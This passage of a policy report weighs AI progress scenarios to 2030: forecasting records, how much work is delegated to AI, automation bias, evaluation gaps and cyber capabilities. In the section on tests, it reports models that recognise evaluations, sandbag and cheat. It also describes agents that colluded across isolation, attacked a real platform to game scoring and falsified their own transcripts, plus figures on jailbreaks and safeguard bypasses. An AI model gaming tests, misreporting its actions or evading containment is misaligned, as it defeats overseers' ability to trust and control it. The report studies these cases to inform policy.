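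The experts' date soon looked too late. The panel had also forecast the longest task length at which AI would succeed 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

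That result was about a year ahead of the "progress continues" curve, though METR's newer set of tasks explains part of the lead. Reaching eight hours from there would take only about 1.4 more doublings. The experts' date of 2030 would be right only if each doubling took roughly three years, several times longer than any recent one. Many panellists probably answered before METR published the result, so the next survey will be a better guide to what they think now.

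The panel is much more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%), so the chance by 2030 must be lower.

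The scenario closest to this definition of AGI is "progress accelerates", because neither requires human-level robots. But the OECD scenario sets no limit on cost, and a majority of panellists might take years to accept that AGI had arrived. The forecast therefore probably understates how likely the panel thinks the scenario is. It does show that most of the experts did not expect anything like this scenario by 2030.

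Even so, their views have moved slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means comparable to electricity and 9 comparable to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The question is about AI's effect on society, which could rise with faster adoption alone.

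### Which way have forecasters erred?

The best long-term forecasting record comes from an earlier tournament on threats to humanity's survival. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Thirty-eight of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI.

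The table shows the probabilities they gave to the scores that AI actually reached, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

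The experts gave the actual outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Superforecasters are good at judging how often things usually change, and may have expected AI to improve at a more ordinary pace. They were also the more sceptical group in the Institute's pilot study of compressed progress. By 2026, however, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, so they don't always predict slower progress.

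A recent forecast about AI in mathematics was also too low. In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. These are the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. It happened in November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't prove that the experts were careless, because things with a 20% chance do happen, and a quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

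Other forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Participants in a survey about 2025 expected the top FrontierMath score to reach 40% by the end of the year, and it reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Participants also overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They may have done better than forecasters in the 2022 tournament because the period was shorter, or because by 2025 forecasters had seen what language models could do.

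Some of the most confident people have instead overestimated how fast AI would improve. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk as saying in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In late 2026, the best models still could not do ordinary work at Epoch AI to the standard of an employee.

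The forecasting record is a reason to give "progress stalls" less weight, and "progress continues" more, than the panel's early forecasts might suggest, at least for mathematics and software. The forecasts that have turned out too low mostly concern problems with definite answers, where AI has improved fastest. Learning on the job, dealing with groups of people and working with physical objects also separate the scenarios, but nobody yet has a comparable record for forecasts about them, so there is no good basis for adjusting those forecasts in either direction.

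## How far will AI systems enter public and private decisions by 2030?

The four scenarios describe what AI could do by 2030 but leave open how many decisions people will hand over to it, so a forecaster who knew which one would come true could still be badly wrong about how much people would use AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the social impact of a given level of ability also depends on where and how organisations deploy AI systems, and on how other people respond. They mention the growing integration of AI into "daily activities and decision processes", but as a description of the present.

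### Advising, acting with approval and acting alone

Multimodality, the ability to handle text, images, sound and video together, is one of the two improvements that matter most inside an organisation. The experts interviewed by Hobbs and colleagues expected it to keep improving until 2030 and to include data from sensors. The council in the earlier examples, which wants its primary school rewired, has much of its information about the building in scanned drawings, photographs of fuse boxes and recordings of meetings. If its AI system handles only text, somebody first has to describe these in writing. A multimodal system can compare a photograph with a drawing and find that a fuse box is missing from the drawing.

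The other improvement is greater autonomy. If the council allows it, the system can respond to the missing fuse box by, for example, asking the surveyor for a new drawing and correcting the tender documents. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a system's access (its connections to the internet, other software and people) and its permissions, such as the right to make payments or open accounts. Even a very capable model can only give advice if it has no access to the council's purchasing software.

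There are roughly three degrees of delegation:

- Advising: the system gives information or a recommendation, and a person decides and acts.
- Acting with approval: the system prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees. Engineers call this keeping a "human in the loop".
- Acting alone: the system decides and acts within limits that people have set, and people look at the results afterwards, if at all.

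The OECD paper does not use this scale, but its descriptions of how much help AI needs fit it fairly well.

| Scenario | Delegation that AI could reliably support | Example at the council's purchasing office |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Advising | AI summarises the bids, and an officer checks the summaries and scores the bids |
| Progress slows | Acting with approval | AI scores the bids and drafts the award letters, and an officer approves them |
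| Progress continues | Acting alone within set limits | AI buys routine supplies up to a spending limit and passes larger contracts to an officer |
| Progress accelerates | Acting alone towards broad goals | AI plans and runs a year's purchasing, and changes the plan if prices rise |

The council could delegate less than this, since human involvement is partly a design choice. It could also delegate more, because it can let AI act alone before the system is reliable, and for some jobs waiting would make little sense. If AI sends one in twenty incoming emails to the wrong department, someone can forward them. But if it wrongly rejects one in twenty applications for housing support, people may lose their homes. How much harm a mistake would do, and how easily someone could undo it, should therefore affect delegation at least as much as the system's ability does.

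### How quickly AI spreads

People have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, at least in the United States. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of US workers were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% the previous December. Adoption ranges from over half the working-age population in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to less than 10% in many poorer economies.

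AI use also varies between industries. The share of US businesses that reported using AI ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. All of these figures are far below the 46% from the survey of workers, probably because they count businesses that use AI in their operations, while the survey includes any worker who asks a chatbot for help. The electrical firm in the earlier examples would be in one of the industries that use AI least.

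The number of people who use AI can also overstate how much they rely on it. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* cites figures showing that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 12 to 84 minutes across all workers.

How long a working technology takes to become widely used depends heavily on the field. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that matched human accuracy in research often needed three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. Small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure or money to adopt AI. Forecasters expect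 the use of self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, missing infrastructure and regulation.

Because of these delays, the four scenarios differ less in some fields than in others. If medical AI still takes three to five years to reach hospitals, a system in widespread use in 2030 must have reached human accuracy between 2025 and 2027. Rapid progress in 2028 and 2029 would come too late to affect most diagnoses in 2030. Software developers, however, might be using a model from early 2029 for much of their work by 2030.

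Experts disagree about whether the delays will last. Some expect organisations to move faster once they see competitors gain from AI, while others think organisations and regulators will need years to adapt however good the technology is. Governments have to plan without knowing who is right, and they risk making rules prematurely if they expect rapid deployment, or making rules that are too weak if they expect it to be slow.

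### The case for AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, make the best-known case that institutions set the pace of AI adoption. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes even electricity and the internet as normal, so the word means that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier technologies, not that they will be small. In his slides, Narayanan writes that these effects will unfold "over decades".

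Their follow-up essay of May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, restates the reasons. Somebody has to turn a new ability into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulation may stand in the way. A more capable model doesn't necessarily shorten any of these steps. If a company released a model in 2029 that assessed benefit claims perfectly, a government would still have to buy it, connect it to old databases, rewrite the appeals procedure and perhaps change the law, so the model would probably decide very few claims in 2030.

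In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The Mayo Clinic is a single employer, and demand for scans may have grown for other reasons. But its experience shows that an organisation can use AI heavily for years while people keep making the decisions.

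Some critics accept much of this. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, citing ordinary economic growth and US unemployment below 5%, but he disagrees about AI's dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that criminals can misuse AI without first reorganising a company, so slow adoption offers no protection against them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, also calls the essay's points about slow adoption good, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use them to play down AI's impact. The objection is fair, because slow adoption delays an effect but is weak evidence of how large it will eventually be.

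Another reply, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. The reply casts doubt on calling such systems normal. Narayanan's example also shows a weakness in the scale of delegation. If a chief executive always followed the system's recommendations, an organisation chart would show AI only as an adviser, even though it would determine the outcomes and so be running the company.

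The argument is also much weaker for individuals than for institutions. People can put a question to a chatbot without a regulator's approval or a redesigned workflow. AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, gained tens of millions of users in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the spread of companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They sensibly conclude that nobody can work out social effects from the technology alone, but this also applies to the prediction that the effects will take decades.

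### Who uses AI, and for what

Official figures on governments' use of AI are old and fairly crude. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes. The US Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Such counts show rapid growth from a low base, but they don't distinguish a tool that drafts emails from one that screens benefit claims. They were also collected before AI agents were very useful, so they can't show how often governments now let AI act.

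Scientists use AI to review literature, analyse data and troubleshoot laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues also describe systems that, under human guidance, designed new proteins for medical use. Researchers then had to check the proteins in a laboratory.

If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, untested ideas will pile up. Similarly, a council that uses AI to draft proposals could give its officials more proposals to choose from, but they would have the same number of meetings in which to approve them.

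AI already does much of the work in software development. Hobbs and colleagues report that most developers use AI tools daily, and cite an estimate that AI wrote 29% of US programmers' Python code in December 2024. But AI sometimes wrote insecure code or exposed confidential information, which kept companies from fully automating programming.

Companies' accounts of AI agents working more independently need careful reading. In May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks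 for very long periods without getting stuck.

Agents that could modernise old software would somewhat weaken the normal-technology argument, because the difficulty of connecting AI to old systems is one of the things that slow adoption. Bengio and colleagues see potential for AI to convert old, vulnerable code into more secure forms. If agents learn to do such work quickly, small firms that could not afford integration might benefit most. But public consultations and clinical trials also slow adoption, and agents can't shorten those in the same way.

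Individuals often use AI as an adviser. By late 2025, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Everyday uses of chatbots include writing, tutoring and looking things up. Answer quality varies a lot with the subject. In one study they cite, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US, but only 12% of questions about everyday culture in Ethiopia.

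Advice from a pleasant-sounding model is not necessarily good either. In another study, models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so someone choosing an adviser by these scores would not have noticed the difference.

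By 2030, AI will probably advise on a large share of office decisions in all four scenarios. The systems available in late 2026 are already useful, and companies will keep extending their use even if progress stalls. How often AI will act on its own is harder to predict. In software, that depends mainly on how reliable AI becomes, so it will differ widely between scenarios. In hospitals, courts and benefits offices, it depends at least as much on law, procurement and who is held responsible for mistakes.

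### When approval is no longer a check

Many organisations will want to keep a person in charge of important decisions, but this protects people only if that person checks the AI system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output without enough scrutiny and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in fields such as aviation, where people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong.

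Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Both conditions are common at work. Accepting a recommendation often takes one click while rejecting it means writing an explanation, and managers may well choose enthusiasts to introduce a new system.

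A high volume of decisions makes this worse. If AI prepares 400 decisions a day and one officer has seven hours to approve them, she can spend 63 seconds on each. In practice the system then acts almost alone, even though she formally approves its decisions. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a future in which such reliance is so widespread that it undermines human control over important parts of society.

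A simple calculation shows why better AI doesn't automatically lead to better decisions:

share of wrong decisions = e × (1 − c)

When a person reviews an AI system's recommendations, the share of decisions that are wrong depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors the person catches. In an invented example, a system is wrong 5% of the time and an officer catches 60% of its errors, so 2% of decisions are wrong. A new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but the officer trusts it so much more that she catches only 10% of its errors. Then 1.8% of decisions are wrong, only slightly fewer than before. Similarly, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well people perform with it.

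People may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. That figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop was roughly a fifth. In the original Polish study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study compared different patients before and after, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

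AI can influence the person's judgement too. In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their texts and in their later beliefs. Chatbots also tend to give answers that match what the user seems to prefer, a tendency called sycophancy. An official who asks whether her plan is good may therefore get agreement when she needs an independent opinion.

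Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce overreliance on AI. People rely on a system more sensibly if they learn early where it fails, and if they have to think slowly before they see or accept its suggestion. Organisations can also hold staff accountable for the decisions they approve, or run "reliance drills" to test whether employees depend too much on AI. The council could add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to each week's batch and count how many its officers catch. All of these measures take time, and organisations usually buy AI systems to save time.

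## Could progress outrun the ability to find risks and build defences?

A council officer who approves a bad bid can usually put it right later. Other mistakes with AI are harder to undo, such as releasing a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. To prevent those, somebody has to notice the danger and build a defence before the harm spreads. The argument that AI could progress too fast for this has five steps:

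1. AI systems can gain dangerous abilities that nobody predicted.
2. Tests before release do not reliably reveal them.
3. Models increasingly recognise tests, and may behave differently in them.
4. Evidence of harm arrives only after people have used a system for a while.
5. Governments and companies then need still more time to respond.

If it takes a year to recognise a danger and two more to respond, people are unprotected for three years, and AI may gain further abilities in the meantime.

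### Abilities that surprise the specialists

Bengio and colleagues write that particular abilities can emerge suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily.

In 2026, AI's ability to break into computer networks grew faster than the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected. AISI tracks how long human experts would need for the security tasks that models complete, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI found that the next models exceeded its earlier trends too. On 1 December, it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest test the first time it tried them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said its chief executive,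 Henry de Zoete (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Surprises of this kind matter most if progress continues or accelerates, because each new generation of models can bring new ones, but they would not disappear if progress stalled. AISI also found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute, so a test that allows little compute can miss abilities that a model already has. People could still discover those abilities years after the last real improvement in models.

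### What tests before release miss

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the evaluation gap, the poor match between how models do in tests and how they behave in use. First, some benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to. For example, a model may use a shortcut to pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Second, good test results don't guarantee good behaviour in use. In a medical study they cite, models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Third, testers can't anticipate everything users will try. Researchers have got past models' safety training just by rewording a harmful request.

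Tests tend to overstate how useful a model will be at work, but they can understate how dangerous it is.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would pass all the runs 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce about 3,000 dangerous incidents a day.

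This problem exists in all four scenarios because it comes from the method of testing, not the speed of progress. But if progress stalls, testers will have until 2030 to study roughly the same systems and learn where their tests go wrong. If it accelerates, companies may replace a model before anyone has finished learning from it.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. In experiments, some models have also done worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. As a result, a dangerous model might look harmless when tested.

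In April 2026, AISI showed that an AI agent in a sealed-off test environment could learn a lot about its surroundings. AISI had tried to hide who was running the agent, but the agent identified the institute and one of the operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because cheating raises scores and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) lowers them, no single adjustment can correct for both.

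In the most serious case, the same month, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

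The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to fool a check that OpenAI had not implemented. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Even small falsifications are a problem because investigators normally start with the transcript to find out what an agent did.

These agents were working on hacking tasks, and one of the models, which OpenAI used internally, was unusually persistent. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do such things. It also does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. The activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended.

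Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means. In an incident at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later analysed why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a software supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. Safety testing has thus become a source of risk, and AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

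Newer models are not clearly better or worse in this respect. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to bypass safety restrictions. But in AISI's simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right because the tests differ, so a buyer who saw only one would be misled.

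An AI system probably uses metacognition to recognise that it is being tested. On the OECD's scale, metacognition stays at level 2 if progress stalls, but reaches level 4 if progress continues and level 5 if it accelerates. In the two faster scenarios, testers would therefore have to deceive systems that notice when something is odd nearly or about as well as people do.

### Evidence that comes late

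Good evidence about harm takes time to collect, and some is never made public. Bengio and colleagues note that victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and that most figures come from databases of reported incidents rather than systematic surveys. Developers know what went wrong during training and internal tests but don't have to publish much of it.

Cyberattacks in 2026 illustrate the delay. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. In late September nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a similar position on 3 November. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked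 rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These statements may be based on slightly different measures. Still, the lack of evidence in September was a poor reason for reassurance, because the rise was just beginning.

METR published its findings comparatively quickly, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But three people had spent only six days at OpenAI, with more than a thousand very long transcripts to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

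According to The Decoder, METR has called for future investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents.

If progress stalls, delays in gathering evidence are a minor problem, because the harms of 2025's systems will be visible well before 2030. If progress slows, regulators have some chance of catching up. In the two faster scenarios, much of the evidence will always be about systems that are no longer the most capable.

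### Laws that take years

Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Suppose a government started work on a law in October 2025 and could enforce it three years later. On the OECD's curves, the length of software tasks that AI completes would by then have doubled if progress stalled, grown 12-fold if it slowed, 35-fold if it continued and about 115-fold if it accelerated. In the "progress continues" scenario, a law drafted for AI that completes two-hour tasks would first apply to AI that completes two-week tasks.

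A well-written law can allow for this by leaving the details to a regulator that can revise them. Delays caused by money and competition are harder to fix. A company that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while most of the harm from an accident may fall on other people. Governments that see AI as a contest between countries face similar pressure.

### Attack and defence in 2026

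AISI's cyber tests allow the clearest comparison of the two sides. The institute builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and checks whether a model can complete an entire attack on them without human help.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (company network) | 3 of 10 |
| By early May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
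| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. It matters more that two companies' models could now complete such an attack. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to a single model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

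The December result is much stronger because Zero Energy, unlike the earlier networks, had no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, less than half what GPT-6 Astra needed. It succeeded in all twelve attempts. That does not prove it always succeeds, but a model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

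Real attackers would face more obstacles. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with the models. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

Safeguards have improved as well. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a roughly even chance of at least one success.

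This is why Bengio and colleagues describe defence-in-depth, in which each safeguard can stop attacks that others miss. If a second, independent check caught 80% of the jailbreaks that got past the model, 1.7% of all attempts would succeed, and an attacker would need about 40 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A company can also close the account of someone who keeps trying. In practice, the layers may share weaknesses. In February, AISI introduced an automated method that gets past the best-defended systems.

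Safeguards of this kind give much less protection once a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. AISI estimated in the summer that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this estimate does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

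If the lag did hold, defenders would have a rough deadline. For example, the council from the earlier examples might pay its suppliers through old software that takes a year to replace. If it started replacing the software when a closed model could first break into such systems, it would finish five to eight months after an open model could do the same.

AI can help to shorten that year. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin reports that Horne gave two examples: large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

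But a fix only protects the organisations that install it. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. This is probably partly because mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose AI fails can try another target, but a hospital whose AI installs a faulty update may have to cancel operations.

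### Thresholds, safety cases and legal duties

Companies have also promised to slow down if their models become too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Many of these frameworks contain if-then commitments, under which the company will apply certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

GPT-6.2 Astra received a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework when it launched in November. This level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI says earlier models had reached only the level below, "High". AISI's results support Astra's Critical rating.

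As Bengio and colleagues summarise the framework, reaching Critical means halting further development until the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI decides how long that pause lasts. Voluntary thresholds in general have this weakness. There are no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to them, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. The companies' frameworks also rarely define an acceptable risk as a number, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power.

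Some frameworks also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to show why a model is safe instead of waiting for somebody to find a danger. But much of the evidence comes from the same kinds of test, so the evaluation gap affects safety cases too. They work best when they do not depend on the model behaving well, for example because the model has no connection to the systems it could damage.

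The EU's AI Act now sets requirements for general-purpose models on transparency, copyright and safety. California requires developers of advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and South Korea has rules for high-impact AI in critical sectors. Many of these laws require disclosure, which should help outsiders learn about a danger sooner but does less to speed up the response. When Bengio and colleagues finished their report, it was too early to tell whether the laws had reduced any risks.

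### Will defences keep up?

The more hopeful view is that AI mostly makes old problems urgent. The NCSC said in November that the new wave of attacks exploited no novel weaknesses, and that the attackers' tools didn't let them do anything they couldn't have done otherwise. On this view, organisations can still protect themselves by installing updates and controlling access properly. Martin takes the agency's point to be that the margin for error is smaller but established security practice still applies.

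Zero Energy weakens that reassurance, because AISI had followed many of those practices and the models still got in. The NCSC's tone changed after the result. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes a changed risk for all organisations. A month earlier, the agency had already warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

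Defenders have one lasting advantage, which is that they can examine their own software before anyone attacks it. The number of flaws in a given program is finite, so enough searching and fixing could eventually leave attackers with little to find. That would favour defence in the long run, and sooner if progress stalls or slows. If progress continues or accelerates, each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, and organisations that update slowly will be vulnerable much of the time. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will gain more. The evidence from 2026 does not settle the question, but it suggests that attackers will have the advantage first.

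Cybersecurity is also the easiest case to measure. No similar series of tests shows whether defences against AI-assisted biological weapons or manipulation are keeping up, and diseases, unlike software flaws, cannot be fixed with an update.

### The evidence dilemma

When AI progresses quickly, governments that act before they have enough evidence may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may come to serious harm in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, and they wrote their report to help policymakers deal with it.

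Rules based on training compute show how early action can go wrong. Some governments used training compute to decide which models needed the most scrutiny, but such rules do not count the compute that developers now use after training. Waiting can also do harm, as old software shows. Horne blames the rising danger on flaws that organisations tolerated for far too long and now have to fix in a hurry.

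A third option is to prepare in advance and act when AI crosses a set threshold. Suppose a government is considering a programme that makes developers test and protect their models, and pays hospitals, banks and water companies to replace vulnerable software. The government could start the programme now, wait for clear evidence of serious harm, or pass the law and set aside the money now but start only when AI can break into a well-defended network without help.

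The table shows the total cost by 2030 in billions of pounds, including the harm that the programme fails to prevent. All the costs are invented. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how much higher the total is than it would be with the best choice for that scenario.

| Choice | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
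| Act early | 20 (18) | 22 (12) | 26 (0) | 40 (0) | 18 |
| Wait for evidence of harm | 2 (0) | 10 (0) | 50 (24) | 120 (80) | 80 |
| Act at a set threshold | 4 (2) | 16 (6) | 30 (4) | 52 (12) | 12 |

Acting at a threshold is never the cheapest choice, but it has the smallest worst-case regret, at £12 billion. Acting early wastes £18 billion if progress stalls, and waiting costs an extra £80 billion if it accelerates. A government that cannot say how likely the scenarios are, and mainly wants to avoid a very bad mistake, would therefore act at a threshold.

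The answer is fairly fragile, though, because it depends on noticing when AI crosses the threshold, which the evaluation gap makes difficult. If each month of delay adds £2 billion to the cost when progress accelerates, a three-month delay brings the largest regret to £18 billion, the same as for acting early. With a four-month delay, acting early is better.

If early action cost £3 billion less in every scenario, the two choices would tie at £15 billion. They would also tie, at £12 billion, if the government ruled out "progress stalls", as the British Government Office for Science effectively does in its newer scenarios. Waiting has the smallest regret only if the government rules out both of the faster scenarios.

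This method ignores probabilities, which is useful when nobody agrees on them but can give an unlikely danger too much influence. If progress could only slow or accelerate, waiting would be better on average than acting at the threshold as long as the chance of acceleration was below about 8%. A government with good reason to believe the chance was that low might prefer to wait.

The government can also start different parts of the programme at different times. Replacing vulnerable software would be useful even if progress stalls, because attackers already exploit it, so it should probably start early. Strict limits on developers would do more harm if they turned out to be unnecessary, so they are better tied to a threshold.

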